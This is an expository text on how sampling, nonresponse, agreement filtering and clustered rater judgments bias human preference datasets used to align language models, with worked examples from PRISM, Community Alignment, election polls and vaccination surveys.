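Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant way, and expressed if raters' choices then follow that difference. If both answers in every pair are secular, a preference for religious answers is not measurable, whoever the raters are. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, considers this lack of variation an underappreciated source of bias and recommends that audits examine the answers as well as the participants.

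PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to talk to a model about something that reflected their values. Yet Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. On abortion, for instance, one answer might give substantial information while another declines to discuss it. The answers in Community Alignment differ more in content and values.

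This difference was deliberate. Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' usual answers vary as much as people's preferences do. They used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

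The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts used one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. For these prompts, a secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it.

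Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The countries looked much alike, which is surprising because the same two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because everyday prompts are less political than the survey's questions about God or abortion. The finding is also a reason for caution about PLURAL, which relies on survey answers to infer which chatbot replies people would like.

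The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models of the time and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred answers that were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's average answer. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved to the opposite side in Hindi.

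The 41% excludes every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive itself, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also discards the most common choice in the US, which was a typical model answer. Including the default shifts people's scores towards self-expression, so the match with the models would probably be better than 41%. Even then, a sizeable group in every country prefers survival values, and opinion remains evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

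A preference dataset's coverage depends on how often each kind of value appears in a set of candidate answers. Developers usually draw candidates independently, by running a model several times with some randomness. In sets of four answers drawn this way, on average only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Extra randomness did not reliably help, since it changes the words more than the values. If every draw had a 4% chance of being traditional, four draws would include at least one traditional answer 15% of the time. Reaching 60% would take 23 draws, far more than most raters would want to read.

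Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four answers together and asked it for responses that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. Although the instruction named no specific values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

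They next tested whether models can learn these values from PRISM, using the opening prompts of its conversations. One version of the data kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and another replaced them with negatively correlated answers from a single model. A GPT-4o judge, not the human participants, chose the answer closest to a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices with three fine-tuning methods, including direct preference optimisation. The same judge compared the answers of the trained and untuned models for the target value. The table gives the range of the trained models' win rates, where 50% means that training made no difference.

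| Target value | PRISM's original answers | Negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Survival | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Secular-rational | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Self-expression | 50–63% | 64–96% |

The judge always favoured the target value, so unrepresentative raters cannot explain the poor results with PRISM's original answers. The likely cause is that the answers to each prompt were too similar. That also explains why the models learned little even about secular-rational values, which most of the answers already shared. Zhang and colleagues say the models failed to learn these preferences. That is slightly too strong for survival values, where 60–65% is a weak but real effect. Showing a model ten examples in its prompt worked less well than training it. For survival values on the smaller model, this method did worse with the negatively correlated answers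 (43%) than with the originals (49%).

Zhang and colleagues caution that two dimensions cannot describe all human values. They are enough to show that ordinary sampling misses something important, but improvement on these two does not prove that the new method covers others. In the training experiment, the judge was right about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival one, measured on 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so its mistakes matter more for whether the models learned the values in question than for the comparison between sampling methods.

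The range of answers also depends on what a single model counts as diverse, so any view it leaves out is missing from the data. Even on the two dimensions tested, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer.

### Near-duplicate answers

A frame can also list the same thing twice. In a telephone survey, someone with two numbers is twice as likely to be selected, so survey researchers halve that person's weight to correct for this. The YouGov survey had a similar problem because Llama's default answer often duplicated one side of the value dimension. Near-duplicates are likely in any preference dataset whose answers come from models that tend to give similar answers.

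Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that such duplicates change the scores of other answers. They study the standard Bradley–Terry reward model with a small penalty on large scores. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, this model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. That average depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

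Three hypothetical descriptions of Paris focus on romance, art and food. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time, and art beats food 75% of the time. Romance comes first with an average win rate of 60%, followed by art at 57.5% and food at 32.5%. Then someone adds a second description of food that is almost identical to the first.

| Description | Average win rate with one food answer | With two |
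|---|---|---|
| Romance | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60% | (60 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 60% |
| Art | (40 + 75) / 2 = 57.5% | (40 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 63.3% |

Art now comes first only because its weakest opponent appears twice. Nobody has changed their mind, and romance still beats art in a direct comparison.

Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting each answer. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In their example, the space is a square, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer very close to one of the answers weighted 0.375 gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the training loss, each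 comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would share the weight of one, and romance would come first again.

Adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the standard method's scores, but not the weighted method's if the duplicate is close enough. The proof of this assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data give the population's true win rate for every pair of answers. Real datasets rarely come close to meeting the second condition, because most answers appear in only one comparison.

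Procaccia and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment without it. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average score from romance to art. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice, because the raters were simulated and the duplicates deliberate.

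The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and where the space of possible answers ends. Two answers that use nearly the same words but take opposite sides on a moral question could be close together in this space, and the method would then treat them as duplicates.

Weighting also cannot make up for a missing answer. The method fills each empty region of the space with the nearest answer in the dataset. If the dataset has no religious reply to the question about grief, the closest secular reply receives the extra weight, and raters' opinions of it are used in place of their opinions of a religious reply they never saw.

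## Nonresponse, self-selection and filtering

Even people inside the sampling frame can be missing from the data. Some decline the invitation, some give up halfway, and developers delete some of the judgments they collect. Each of these losses biases the result if it removes some opinions more often than others.

### When taking part depends on opinion

Let pᵢ be the chance that person i takes part, and let yᵢ be 1 if that person prefers answer A and 0 if they prefer B. With many participants, the recorded share for A is close to Σpᵢyᵢ / Σpᵢ. Subtracting the true share gives

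nonresponse bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where p̄ is the average chance of taking part. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is the average of the products pᵢyᵢ minus the product of the two averages. Coverage error is the special case in which some people's chance is zero.

Suppose a population is evenly divided between A and B, and 4% of those who prefer A take part, compared with 6% of those who prefer B. The average chance of taking part is 0.05. If preferring A is coded as 1 and preferring B as 0, the average product of preference and chance of taking part is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The covariance is 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.005, and the bias is −0.005 / 0.05, or minus ten percentage points. A's share in the dataset is therefore 40%, whether there are a thousand participants or a million. A simple random sample of 25 people has a standard error of ten points, so an estimate from these volunteers can never be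 more accurate than one from 25 people chosen at random.

That figure of 25 is an effective sample size. The term's older meaning, from the statistician Leslie Kish, accounts only for the precision lost through uneven weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) distinguishes the two meanings because Kish's ignores bias.

The bias depends on the ratio of the two participation rates. Rates of 40% and 60% would also produce a recorded share of 40%, even though half the population had answered. If A's supporters take part at r times the rate of B's in an evenly divided population, the effective sample size cannot exceed ((1 + r) / (1 − r))².

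| Participation of A's supporters relative to B's | Recorded share for A | Highest possible effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48.7% | 1,521 |
| 90% | 47.4% | 361 |
| 80% | 44.4% | 81 |
| 67% | 40.0% | 25 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9 |

### Meng's identity

Nobody observes people's chances of taking part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used a version of the formula based on who actually took part. Let Rᵢ be 1 if person i is in the data and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the fraction of the population sampled, and the error of the recorded average is exactly Cov(R, y) / f.

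A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and holding the opinion. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are correct, however the researcher obtained it. Setting the squared error equal to σ²/n, the variance of a simple random sample of n people, gives

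effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Meng estimated ρ after the 2016 US presidential election, when the true result was known. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study had surveyed 64,600 people, most of them from YouGov's opt-in panel. He compared the unweighted answers of the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters with the result in each state. The state estimates of ρ centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's supporters and on about −0.005 for Donald Trump's.

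He then imagined combining the election's polls into one sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. With f = 0.01 and ρ = −0.005, the effective sample size is

0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 400

The margin of error is therefore about five points, whereas the usual formula gives 0.06 points for 2.3 million people. In a random sample of any size from this population, ρ would typically be about 0.00007. A correlation of 0.005 is 76 times as large, so the estimate misses the truth by about 76 times the standard error of a random sample of 2.3 million.

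The figure of 400 depends on applying a correlation from a small sample to a much larger one. That step is doubtful, because ρ depends on sample size as well as on how selective participation is. If a share s of the population holds an opinion, and Δ is the difference in participation rates between those who hold it and those who do not, then

ρ = Δ × √(s(1 − s) / (f(1 − f)))

If ten times as many people on each side take part, Δ and f both rise tenfold and the recorded share stays the same, but ρ roughly triples.

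The confirmed voters in Meng's data were about 0.026% of everyone who voted, so a correlation of −0.005 means an error of about 15 points and an effective sample size of about 10. An equally selective 1% sample would have the same error and effective sample size, but its correlation would be about −0.03. Keeping the correlation at −0.005 assumes that the error falls to 2.5 points as the sample grows to 1%. Meng expects the correlation to be fairly stable across similar studies, and a pool of many polls may well be less selective than a single panel, but the effective sample size of 2.3 million responses could still be far below 400.

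The problem is worse with a smaller sample. For 1,500 raters from the same population, a correlation of −0.005 would imply an error of 98 points, which is impossible if opinion is evenly divided. The largest possible correlation in a sample that small is about 0.0025 in magnitude. A developer who wants to use an election survey to judge how selective a rater panel is should therefore use the survey's ratio of participation rates rather than its correlation.

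The correlation is more useful when the sampling fraction barely changes. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same survey's 60,000 respondents in 2024. The survey had matched its panel members to US adults on traits such as gender and race, much as PRISM matched its US and UK participants to the census. Among confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump was still −0.0030. State samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas, but the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. The state figures include respondents who did not vote, but restricting the data to confirmed voters reduces the typical error only from 13 points to 12.

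Chooi also used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 estimates, which cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the selection bias was similar in both years. Preference datasets have no past election results against which to measure their bias.

### The *Literary Digest* and the vaccination surveys

The *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll collected over two million ballots. Its final count, which History Matters reprints in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*, gave Roosevelt 42.9% of the two-party vote, but he won 62.5%. That 19.6-point error is about what we would expect from a random sample of six voters.

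Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tried to separate the effect of the mailing list from that of nonresponse, using a May 1937 Gallup poll that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. After weighting the answers of the 764 people who remembered receiving a ballot, Lusinchi estimated that 56.6% of those on the list supported Roosevelt. By this estimate, the list caused 5.9 points of the *Digest*'s error and nonresponse caused 13.7. About 31% of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with 18% of Roosevelt's.

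It is uncertain how much of the error came from the list and how much from nonresponse. In the Gallup poll, 64% of recipients said they had returned their ballots, but only 24% had, and Lusinchi had to assume that the same corrections applied to people who had not replied. An earlier, unweighted analysis by the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both analyses found that Roosevelt would have led if everyone on the list had replied.

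Weighting the ballots by wealth would probably have left much of the bias in place, because Landon's supporters replied at higher rates than Roosevelt's among car owners, telephone owners and people who had neither, although some of these groups were small. Lusinchi attributes the difference to strong opposition to the New Deal.

The magazine had some warning. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* (Chance, Kerr and Palmer) calculated that the magazine's polls had overstated the Republican share by an average of about 5 points per state in 1924 and 7 in 1928. But the average error in 1932 was only 0.3 points, so correcting the 1936 poll by the error at the previous election would have changed almost nothing.

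*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct test, using the US vaccination campaign of 2021. It compared the share of people who told three surveys they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with the true share, taken from the government's count of doses.

| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Error in May 2021 |
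|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Facebook users, invited at random | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per round | random households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | an online panel recruited from random postal addresses | 4 points |

Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size was below 10 in April. Its published margin of error was too small to see on a graph. Axios–Ipsos had wider margins, which included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

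Both large surveys invited people at random, so random selection alone did not protect them from error. About 7.5% of the people the Household Pulse contacted replied, compared with about half of the Axios–Ipsos panel members. Ipsos also gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none.

Better weighting explains only a little of the difference. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education or race, but the Household Pulse did and was still off by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues weighted one round of Axios–Ipsos by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high at the time. The surveys' questions also differed slightly. A small sample does not guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

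Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but argued that it was built to follow trends and compare places. A bias that is the same everywhere does not affect such comparisons. They calculated that researchers would have needed a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also objected that ρ is hard to interpret if some respondents misreport their vaccination status. Bradley and colleagues pointed out that the survey also got the trend wrong, overestimating how fast vaccination was rising.

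This defence matters for preference data because a reward model also has to rank answers. If volunteers rate every answer more generously than the public would, the ranking is unaffected, but if they are more secular than the public, they will favour secular answers over religious ones more than the public would, which can change the ranking. A volunteer panel may therefore be adequate for judging which explanation is clearer but misleading on contested items.

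### Where preference data lose people

Small differences in dropout compound when people can drop out at several points. Suppose A's supporters are 10% less likely than B's to get through each of five steps: joining a panel, accepting the task, finishing it, answering a particular prompt and passing the quality checks. They then take part at 59% of the rate of B's supporters. As a result, only 37% of an evenly divided population appears to favour A, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 15.

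Nobody records the values of people who never consider joining a panel, so developers have little information about the first of these losses. Outsiders often can't compare the raters' backgrounds with the public's. After 2022, developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were, according to a review that Xu and colleagues cite.

Raters who stop early also lose influence, because standard reward model training gives each comparison equal weight, regardless of who made it. The covariance formula still applies if pᵢ is the number of comparisons that person i contributes. If equal numbers of A's and B's supporters begin, but A's supporters stop after 40 comparisons on average and B's after 60, the recorded share for A is again 40%. This imbalance would not appear in a table of the raters' ages and countries.

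Skipped prompts have a similar effect on single items. A rater might skip a question about abortion because it is distressing or none of the answers is acceptable to them. The rater still counts in the dataset's demographic totals, but their view is missing on a subject where it may differ most from other people's.

Optional feedback adds another kind of selection, because people who feel strongly are probably more likely to give it. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool that volunteers use to donate their chatbot conversations. They can give a thumbs up or down to a whole conversation or, in one interface, to each answer. The ratings come from people who installed the tool, shared their conversations and chose to leave feedback.

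The three answers below show how clicking habits can distort such ratings. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Users who like it | Share of those users who click | Share of the others who click | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 5% | 44% |
| B | 60% | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| C | 70% | 1% | 10% | 19% |

Most users like each of the three answers, but most of the clicks on each are negative. A and B are still ranked correctly because users who like them click at the same rate for both, and so do users who dislike them. C ranks below B, although more people like it, because its critics are angrier and click twice as often as critics of A and B. A developer might want strong objections to count for more, but can't tell from these clicks whether many people object mildly or fewer people object strongly.

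No published study appears to have measured how chatbot users who leave feedback differ in their values from those who do not. Researchers could test this by asking a random sample of the silent users to rate the same answers. The available evidence concerns what people use chatbots for. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors come to test models against each other, with WildChat, whose users received free access in return for sharing their conversations. The Arena conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and poorly defined tasks, while WildChat's involve more complex instructions. People's reasons for taking part evidently affect which prompts enter the data, but this comparison does not show whether those reasons also affect which answers people prefer.

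### How agreement filters remove contested items

Developers also discard judgments after collecting them. They may remove inconsistent raters, keep only the comparisons most useful for training a reward model, or drop items on which raters disagree. The last method, an agreement filter, is meant to remove mistakes. Suppose everyone would prefer the same answer if they read carefully, but each rater mistakenly picks the other answer one time in ten. If three raters judge each item and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, the share of correct judgments rises from 90% to 99.9%.

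The same rule has a different effect when people disagree because their values differ. If a share s of the population prefers A, three randomly chosen raters are unanimous with probability

s³ + (1 − s)³

and five raters with probability s⁵ + (1 − s)⁵.

| Split in the population | Items kept, three raters | Majority's share of kept judgments | Items kept, five raters | Majority's share of kept judgments |
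|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 86% | over 99.9% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 80–20 | 52% | 98.5% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 60–40 | 28% | 77% | 9% | 88% |
| 50–50 | 25% | 50% | 6% | 50% |

The filter is more likely to remove items the more evenly they divide people. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, of which 600 split 95–5 and 400 are contested and split 60–40. With three raters per item, about 515 of the lopsided items remain but only 112 of the contested ones, so the contested share falls from 40% to 18%. This is nonresponse bias with items in place of people, because an item's chance of staying in the data depends on how much people disagree about it.

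The contested items that survive filtering also misrepresent opinion. On an 80–20 item, the minority's choice makes up 20% of the judgments before filtering and 1.5% afterwards. Hiring more raters per item makes this worse if the developer still requires unanimity, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees. A test set built with the same filter would not reveal the loss, since it would also contain few contested items.

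How much this matters depends on how many disagreements are mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. At those rates, a filter that dropped every disagreement would discard about three legitimate differences of judgment for each mistake. Some of those differences come from unclear prompts rather than different values, but the filter would still be a poor choice for anyone trying to represent a population.

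Developers can filter people in the same way. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT contractors favoured people who agreed with its researchers, so raters with different values were less likely to be hired. A less destructive approach is to keep every rater's judgment and mark the items on which raters disagree, so that developers can check those items for mistakes.

### When a small sample beats a large one

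The vaccination surveys support an argument for small datasets, because they show that spending money on reaching reluctant people can be more useful than spending it on extra volunteers. Suppose a developer invites 300 people at random from the evenly divided population. With reminders, fair pay and help with the software, 80% of A's supporters and 90% of B's take part. Of the 255 raters, 47% favor A, and the effective sample size is about 135. In the earlier example, where the participation rates were 4% and 6%, even a million volunteers gave an effective sample size of only 25.

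A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey if it covers most of the population. Meng compared a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to records that cover 80% of the population. The records are more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. The same could be true of a chatbot company's feedback data if most of its users gave feedback and the company wanted to represent only its users. This is very unlikely if the company relies on optional clicks or wants to represent the public.

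A developer could also make a small representative dataset out of a large biased one. Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, proposes this as a way to trade quantity for quality. In the first example, a developer with 4,000 judgments for A and 6,000 for B could keep all the A judgments and a random two-thirds of the B judgments, leaving 8,000 that split evenly. But this works only if the developer knows the two participation rates, which can't be worked out from the dataset because it contains no information about people who stayed away.

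The advantage of a small sample therefore depends on how the developer recruits it. The developer has to invite a random selection from a frame that covers the target population, and the follow-up has to reach the people least willing to take part. Raising the response rate is not enough. If extra effort raised participation from 4% to 12% among A's supporters but from 6% to 30% among B's, the recorded share for A would fall from 40% to 29%. To detect this, the developer has to question some of the people who refused at first, through more persistent contact or higher pay, and compare their choices with everyone else's.

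Most curated preference datasets do not meet these conditions. Their makers choose carefully among volunteers, whereas Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel from random addresses, so its success is weak evidence for these datasets. A developer could hire a similarly recruited panel to judge a few hundred of the same items, then compare its choices with those of the curated raters. The comparison would have to include the items on which raters disagree, because filtering for agreement would remove the cases most likely to show a difference.

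## Clustered judgments and the design effect

Even a panel with no selection bias can give imprecise results if a few people make most of the comparisons. Suppose one rater chooses between religious and secular answers 500 times and nearly always picks the secular one. The developer learns a lot about that rater but very little about anyone else. Survey researchers call such judgments clustered, and the design effect measures how much clustering reduces precision.

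### Kish's formula

Suppose A raters each make m comparisons, always between a more cautious answer and a less cautious one. Code each choice as 1 if the rater picked the cautious answer and 0 if not. Then

choice = population average + rater's tendency + remainder

where a rater's tendency is the gap between how often that person picks cautious answers and how often the population does. If σ² is the total variance of the choices, the intraclass correlation ρ is the share of it that comes from differences between raters. The tendencies have a variance of ρσ², and the remainder has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ².

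Averaging one rater's choices shrinks the remainder, because its ups and downs partly cancel. The rater's tendency is the same in every choice, so it does not shrink. The variance of one rater's average is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / m = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over all the raters divides this by A. If Am different people had made one comparison each, the variance would have been σ²/(Am). The ratio of the two variances is

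design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 comparisons per rater and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the data are about half as informative as the same number of independent comparisons.

Anglin suggests using the average number of comparisons per rater as an approximation when some raters do more work than others. This can greatly overstate the effective sample size when a few people do most of the work, as 28 of the 115 raters did in HH. Suppose those 28 made 80% of the roughly 169,000 comparisons, in equal shares. With ρ = 0.05, the average workload of 1,470 gives an effective sample size of about 2,270. The exact calculation averages workload over comparisons instead of raters, which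 gives a workload of about 3,940 and an effective sample size of only about 850.

### Why more comparisons stop helping

As m grows, the effective sample size Am / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] rises towards A/ρ but never exceeds it. Forty raters with ρ = 0.05 can never be worth more than 800 independent comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula round to show how many judgments from a single cluster give a chosen effective size n₀. With A raters, the number needed is

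n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ/A)

| Effective sample size wanted | Comparisons needed from 40 raters, ρ = 0.05 | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 253 | 6 |
| 400 | 760 | 19 |
| 700 | 5,320 | 133 |
| 790 | about 60,000 | about 1,500 |
| 800 | no number is enough | – |

If ρ is 0.05 and each ranking counts as one judgment, the 33,207 rankings by InstructGPT's contractors provide about as much information as 780 independent ones, which is less than a thousand people would provide by making one comparison each.

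An effective sample size of 800 is reasonable for estimating one percentage, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. But if ρ is 0.2, the maximum effective sample size for 40 raters falls to 200 and the margin of error doubles to about 7 points.

The same limit applies when a developer asks one AI model to judge an item several times instead of asking other judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

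### PRISM as an example

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) converted PRISM's scores into 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters, about 41 pairs each. They then selected a panel of 145 raters to match US adults on seven traits, which left 5,737 pairs. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of ρ for PRISM, so the table shows the effective sample size of each dataset at two assumed values of ρ.

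| Dataset | Pairs | Raters | Effective size, ρ = 0.05 | Effective size, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 57,750 | 1,394 | about 19,100 | about 6,400 |
| Panel | 5,737 | 145 | about 1,960 | about 660 |

With ρ = 0.2, both datasets have reached about 91% of their ceilings, so asking the same people for more comparisons would add little.

These figures are probably too high, because many of the pairs come from the same turn of a conversation. PRISM's participants scored up to four answers to their opening prompt and two answers to each later message. Sana and colleagues paired every two answers from the same turn that had different scores, so an opening turn can produce up to six pairs. PRISM has about 19,200 later turns, which produce at most one pair each, so at least two-thirds of the 57,750 pairs come from opening turns.

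The six pairs derived from one rater's scores for four answers are not independent, because a rater who scores A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. If a developer used these pairs to estimate how often raters choose the more cautious answer, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from four independent comparisons, even if the rater ranked the answers at random. Under the same assumption, the 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking of nine answers would give about as much precision as 14 independent comparisons.

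Allowing for this overlap reduces PRISM's effective size from 19,100 to roughly 17,000. The loss is greater if a rater's reaction to a topic affects every pair in a turn. For instance, a participant who asks about abortion may give a low rating to every answer that avoids the question. If such reactions raised the correlation between pairs in the same turn to 0.4, the effective size would be about 14,000.

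### The correlation depends on how choices are coded

A developer can easily get a misleading estimate of ρ because many preference datasets record a choice by its position, such as left or right. Suppose half the raters pick the cautious answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. If the software randomly puts the cautious answer on the left half the time, every rater picks the left answer 50% of the time. The ρ calculated from these positions is therefore zero, even though the raters differ in how often they choose the cautious answer.

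If the developer instead codes the same choices by whether the rater picked the cautious answer, the raters' averages are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a variance between raters of 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.25, so ρ is 0.36. With 50 comparisons per rater, the design effect is 18.6 under this coding, compared with 1 when the developer codes choices by position. Choices coded by position would be clustered only if some raters habitually favoured one side of the screen.

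A dataset therefore has a different ρ for each trait. If all the raters are competent, ρ should be close to zero for preferring correct arithmetic, and 40 people may be plenty. But ρ could be large for preferring religious answers. The same pairs can therefore measure one preference precisely and another poorly.

This matters for reward models because they learn how much people care about particular traits. If the importance people place on politeness has variance v across the population, an estimate of its average from A raters has a variance of at least v/A, however many comparisons those raters make. The usual training loss does not account for this limit because it treats every comparison as independent.

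Testing the reward model on more comparisons from the same people can hide the problem, because the model may do well by learning those people's tastes. When a text classifier will be used on new people, Anglin recommends putting all of a person's texts in either the training data or the test data, and the same rule would suit a reward model.

Anglin also used simulations to test how clustering affects margins of error. The simulated classifier was 90% accurate on average but did better on some people's texts than on others', with ρ of about 0.1. With about three texts per person, a common method that ignores clustering produced 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy only about 92% of the time. The shortfall was larger with about 30 texts per person. A developer can avoid most of this error by resampling people first and then texts within each person, with a small correction for samples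 with few people.

### Raters crossed with prompts

Comparisons can also resemble one another because they concern the same prompt. Almost everyone may prefer the cautious answer to a question about drug doses, for example. Raters and prompts are crossed, meaning that one rater judges many prompts and several raters may judge the same prompt. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, point out that most studies of differences between raters ignore this structure. A model that includes it is

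choice = population average + rater's tendency + prompt's tendency + residual

If A raters make n comparisons on B prompts, and the work is evenly spread, then

variance of the average = σ²(rater)/A + σ²(prompt)/B + σ²(residual)/n

Each term shrinks only when its own denominator grows. The table shows the three terms for 10,000 comparisons, in hundred-thousandths of the total variance. It assumes that raters account for 10% of the variance, prompts for 20% and the residual for 70%.

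| Raters | Prompts | Rater term | Prompt term | Residual term | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 7 | 193 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 7 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3,704 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5,263 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 400 | 7 | 240 |

With 2,000 prompts, moving from 20 to 1,000 raters increases the effective sample size 19-fold, even though the number of comparisons stays the same. If opinion is evenly divided, the standard error falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.8. Adding prompts barely reduces the error with 20 raters, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few people. But a developer who gives 1,000 raters only 50 prompts also loses much of the benefit of having so many raters, unless those 50 prompts are the only ones that matter.

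The best available evidence on the size of these terms comes from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted a crossed model to about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. The estimates in their simplest model imply that, on an underlying scale of perceived safety, differences between raters account for about 28% of the variance and differences between conversations for about 32%. For evenly split yes-or-no answers, the rater share corresponds to a ρ of about 0.18.

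In one part of the collection, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, and removing 19 unreliable raters left 36,400 ratings (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Given the variance shares from Homan and colleagues, those ratings estimate average perceived safety about as precisely as 270 ratings would if each came from a different person rating a different conversation. About three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of raters.

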